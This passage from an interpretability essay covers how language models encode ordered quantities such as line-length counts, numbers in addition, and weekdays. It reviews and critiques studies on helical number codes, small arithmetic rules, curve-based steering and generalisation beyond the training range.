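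Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word along perpendicular directions. The model should break the line when the next word is longer than the remaining space, and a flat boundary can separate these cases from the rest. In a three-dimensional projection of real activations, such a boundary distinguished line breaks from other tokens with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

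Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the count by changing the text. In records of changes to computer code, the characters "@@" mark a place where counting may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, some counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted the break. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect. The most disruptive were largely code symbols that also drew attention away from the line break.

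Line breaking also avoids the worry about text, because line width is a property of the text itself, and training on text rewards the model for getting it right.

A model can encode the count without using it well. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the measurements on open models with lines of 150 characters. A linear probe predicted the count about equally well in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, with R² of 0.744 and 0.724, but the smaller model predicted 36.1 per cent of the line breaks and the larger one 63.8 per cent. The larger model may make better use of the count, or it may just be better at guessing the next word, which is also needed to decide whether to break the line. T-Tech made no interventions that could distinguish between these explanations.

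### Rotation or many small rules

Studies of addition have produced two accounts of how language models use the numbers they encode. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, conclude that three mid-sized models place numbers on a generalised helix. One component of a number's position increases with the number's size, and several others go round circles with different periods. The models add by combining the angles, as the modular addition networks do. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm.

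The sum 47 + 25 can be found by adding angles on two circles, one with period 10 and the other with period 100. On the first circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same angle as 72 degrees and represents a last digit of 2. On the second, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 47 is at 169.2 degrees and 25 is at 90. These add up to 259.2 degrees, the angle for the number 72.

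A model could instead add positions along a line, but noise would cause more errors. If the numbers from 0 to 99 lie evenly on a line of length 2, neighbours are 0.02 apart. On the two circles of radius 1, every pair of numbers is at least 0.62 apart. Noise of 0.1 would ruin the answer on the line but rarely matter on the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models use the Clock for this reason, and compare this choice to people adding with decimal digits instead of a slide rule. They report preliminary evidence that one of the models, GPT-J, would be considerably less accurate if it relied on its noisy linear code.

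Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models instead do arithmetic with many small rules. Each rule responds to numbers in a certain range, or with a certain remainder after division, and favours matching answers. For 47 + 25, one rule might respond when the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 25 and 29, and favour answers from 70 to 78. Another might respond to last digits of 7 and 5 and favour answers that end in 2. Together the two rules pick out 72, although neither computes the sum.

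These accounts overlap. A unit that responds to answers ending in 2 could be using the last-digit circle, where 2 sits at 72 degrees. It could take the cosine of the difference between the sum's angle and 72 degrees, and respond only if the result is above 0.9. The cosine is 1 for answers ending in 2, 0.81 for those ending in 1 or 3, and less for the rest, so the unit behaves exactly like a rule about remainders. Similarly, a rule about a range needs only two thresholds if the numbers are encoded in order along a line, but a separate weight for every number in the range if their codes are unordered.

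On the Clock account, the model first computes the sum with a method that works for every pair of numbers, and then these units respond. On the small-rules account, the units can instead map features of the two inputs directly to likely answers, and the model appears to have a general method only because it has enough rules.

Writing a chosen point on the helix into the activations doesn't show whether a model adds by rotation or by a set of small rules. Wurgaft and colleagues note that Kantamneni and Tegmark used an intervention of this kind. If the answer changes correctly, the model must be using the helix, but it could do so with either method. Damaging the later stages would reveal more. Disabling a rule for 45–49 plus 25–29 should cause errors mainly on those sums. If the model instead computes sums by a general method, removing the last-digit circle from the result should cause last-digit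 errors on all sums alike. In a small model trained from scratch, researchers could also leave all the sums of 45–49 plus 25–29 out of training. A rotation learned from other sums would still give the right answers, while a set of rules would fail on the omitted sums unless rules for neighbouring ranges happened to cover them.

A large model may also use both circles and rules for individual digits. Levy and Geva found errors with one wrong digit in an otherwise correct answer. These errors fit either method, because the circle or rule for one digit can fail while the others work. Beckmann and Queloz argue that "parallel mechanisms" are a general feature of language models and make the models' understanding very different from ours. If so, disabling one method might reveal little, because another could take over.

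### Moving along the curve

Researchers often change a model's output by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations. This moves the activations in a straight line. If a variable's values lie on a curve, the line leaves the curve and passes through activations that the model does not normally produce.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a straight line with steering them along a curve. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for months, letters and ages. They also drew a curve, which they call the behaviour manifold, through the model's output probabilities.

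To measure distance between outputs, they used the Hellinger distance. For two lists of probabilities, it is

√(1 − (√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)),

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that share no possible answer. Suppose the model always gives the correct day a probability of 0.9 and each neighbouring day 0.05. The outputs for Monday and Tuesday are then 0.76 apart, those for Monday and Wednesday 0.97, and those for Monday and Thursday 1. The outputs keep some order because the model's small doubts fall on neighbouring days. Added up step by step along the curve, the distances are 0.76, 1.52 and 2.28.

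The table shows how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the behaviour manifold. For the four question tasks, it also shows how far the outputs strayed from that manifold during steering (lower is better).

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight across | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
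| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 | | |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 | | |
| Video model | 0.99 | 0.06 | | |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that activations and behaviour are approximately isometric, up to scale. Steering along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday moved the model's answer through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas steering in a straight line tended to make the probability jump between non-adjacent days. They also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the behaviour manifold. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages.

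These experiments show that the activations control the answers, but they are weaker evidence for order than they appear. The researchers drew both curves through the days in their known order, so even one-hot codes would have given a near-perfect correlation along them. Steering along a curve through such codes would also move the answer from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, whereas a straight path would come no closer to Tuesday than to Saturday.

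The correlations for straight distances are lower but are better evidence of order, because straight distances between activations don't depend on the curve that the researchers drew through them. If the outputs were evenly spaced, seven days on a perfect circle would give a correlation of 0.99, and seven one-hot codes would give none. The measured 0.89 for weekdays is close to the value for a circle. The 0.36 for ages is hard to interpret, since a long curve with many bends could produce it even if the ages were in perfect order along the curve.

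The grid and cylinder provide a different kind of evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to positions on a grid and prompted the model with a long random walk in which each step went to a neighbouring word, so the model had to learn from the prompt which words were neighbours. Straight-line distances between the activations correlated at 0.90 with distances on the behaviour surface, and steering could move the model's predictions along a row while hardly changing the column. This order can't come from how the words usually occur in text, and the model needs the neighbour relations to predict the next word.

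Layer 28 is also close to the end of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The activations there largely encode the answer, so their arrangement unsurprisingly resembles that of the outputs. The line-break count is a better test of whether a network uses order in a calculation, because the model computes it as an intermediate step toward a different answer. Wurgaft and colleagues leave such intermediate quantities to future work.

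The video model learned to predict the next frame of a simple game in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Its activations for the car's position lie on a curve that folds back on itself, so distant positions can have nearby activations. This explains the correlation of only 0.06 for straight distances. The researchers calculated the model's "behaviour" from how close each activation was to the average activation for each position, instead of measuring it independently. The two curves therefore come from the same numbers, which makes the 0.99 less impressive than it looks.

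The frames the model generated are more useful evidence. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve, the car climbed smoothly. When they moved it along a straight path instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

### Values beyond the training range

A network may use an ordered code correctly for values between 1 and 100 and still fail at 130. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a sceptical view that language models succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples and are unreliable when they extrapolate.

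Most experiments on ordered codes test new combinations of familiar values. Networks that learn a ranking from neighbouring pairs are tested on new pairs, but not on items ranked above or below all those they have seen. In modular addition, every residue can appear in training, so there are no larger values to test. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adapts to line widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line, but these widths are common in ordinary text.

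Language models can sometimes generalize beyond the training range of a variable by ignoring that variable. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on text with adjacent subjects and verbs still produced correct agreement when many words separated the two. These distances were outside the training range, but agreement doesn't depend on distance, so this success doesn't require an ordered code for distance.

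The geometry suggests which failures to look for. T-Tech found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the representation of character count completes a turn on the first two PCA axes about every 155 characters. If that rotation continued, a line of 200 characters would have the same angle as one of 45, and the model would need another part of the representation to tell them apart. The period may depend on the use of 150-character lines, since PCA tends to fit its waves to the range of the data. Testing lines of 200 characters would show whether the curve continues, repeats or stops near the state for 150.

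The outcome would help locate the failure. If the states continued in order but the line breaks were wrong, later layers would be misreading the states. If the state for 200 coincided with the state for 45, the code would be periodic. If the state for 200 was the same as the state for 150, the network would have a counter that works only up to 150. In each case, the failure would show that the model had learned a method for a limited range instead of a general way to count. The counts from 1 to 150 could still be ordered, and the model could still use that order.

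Errors in addition could be similarly informative. If a model relied only on circles with periods of 10 and 100, it would answer 60 + 70 with 30, because 130 and 30 have the same angles on both circles. A model with rules only for answers up to 100 might instead give a number near 100.

Correct answers outside the training range would not prove that a network has an ordered code either. To add two 20-digit numbers column by column, a network needs the result for each pair of digits, with and without a carried 1. It could store these 200 cases using ten arbitrary labels for the digits, and then add numbers far larger than any in its training data without representing their size.
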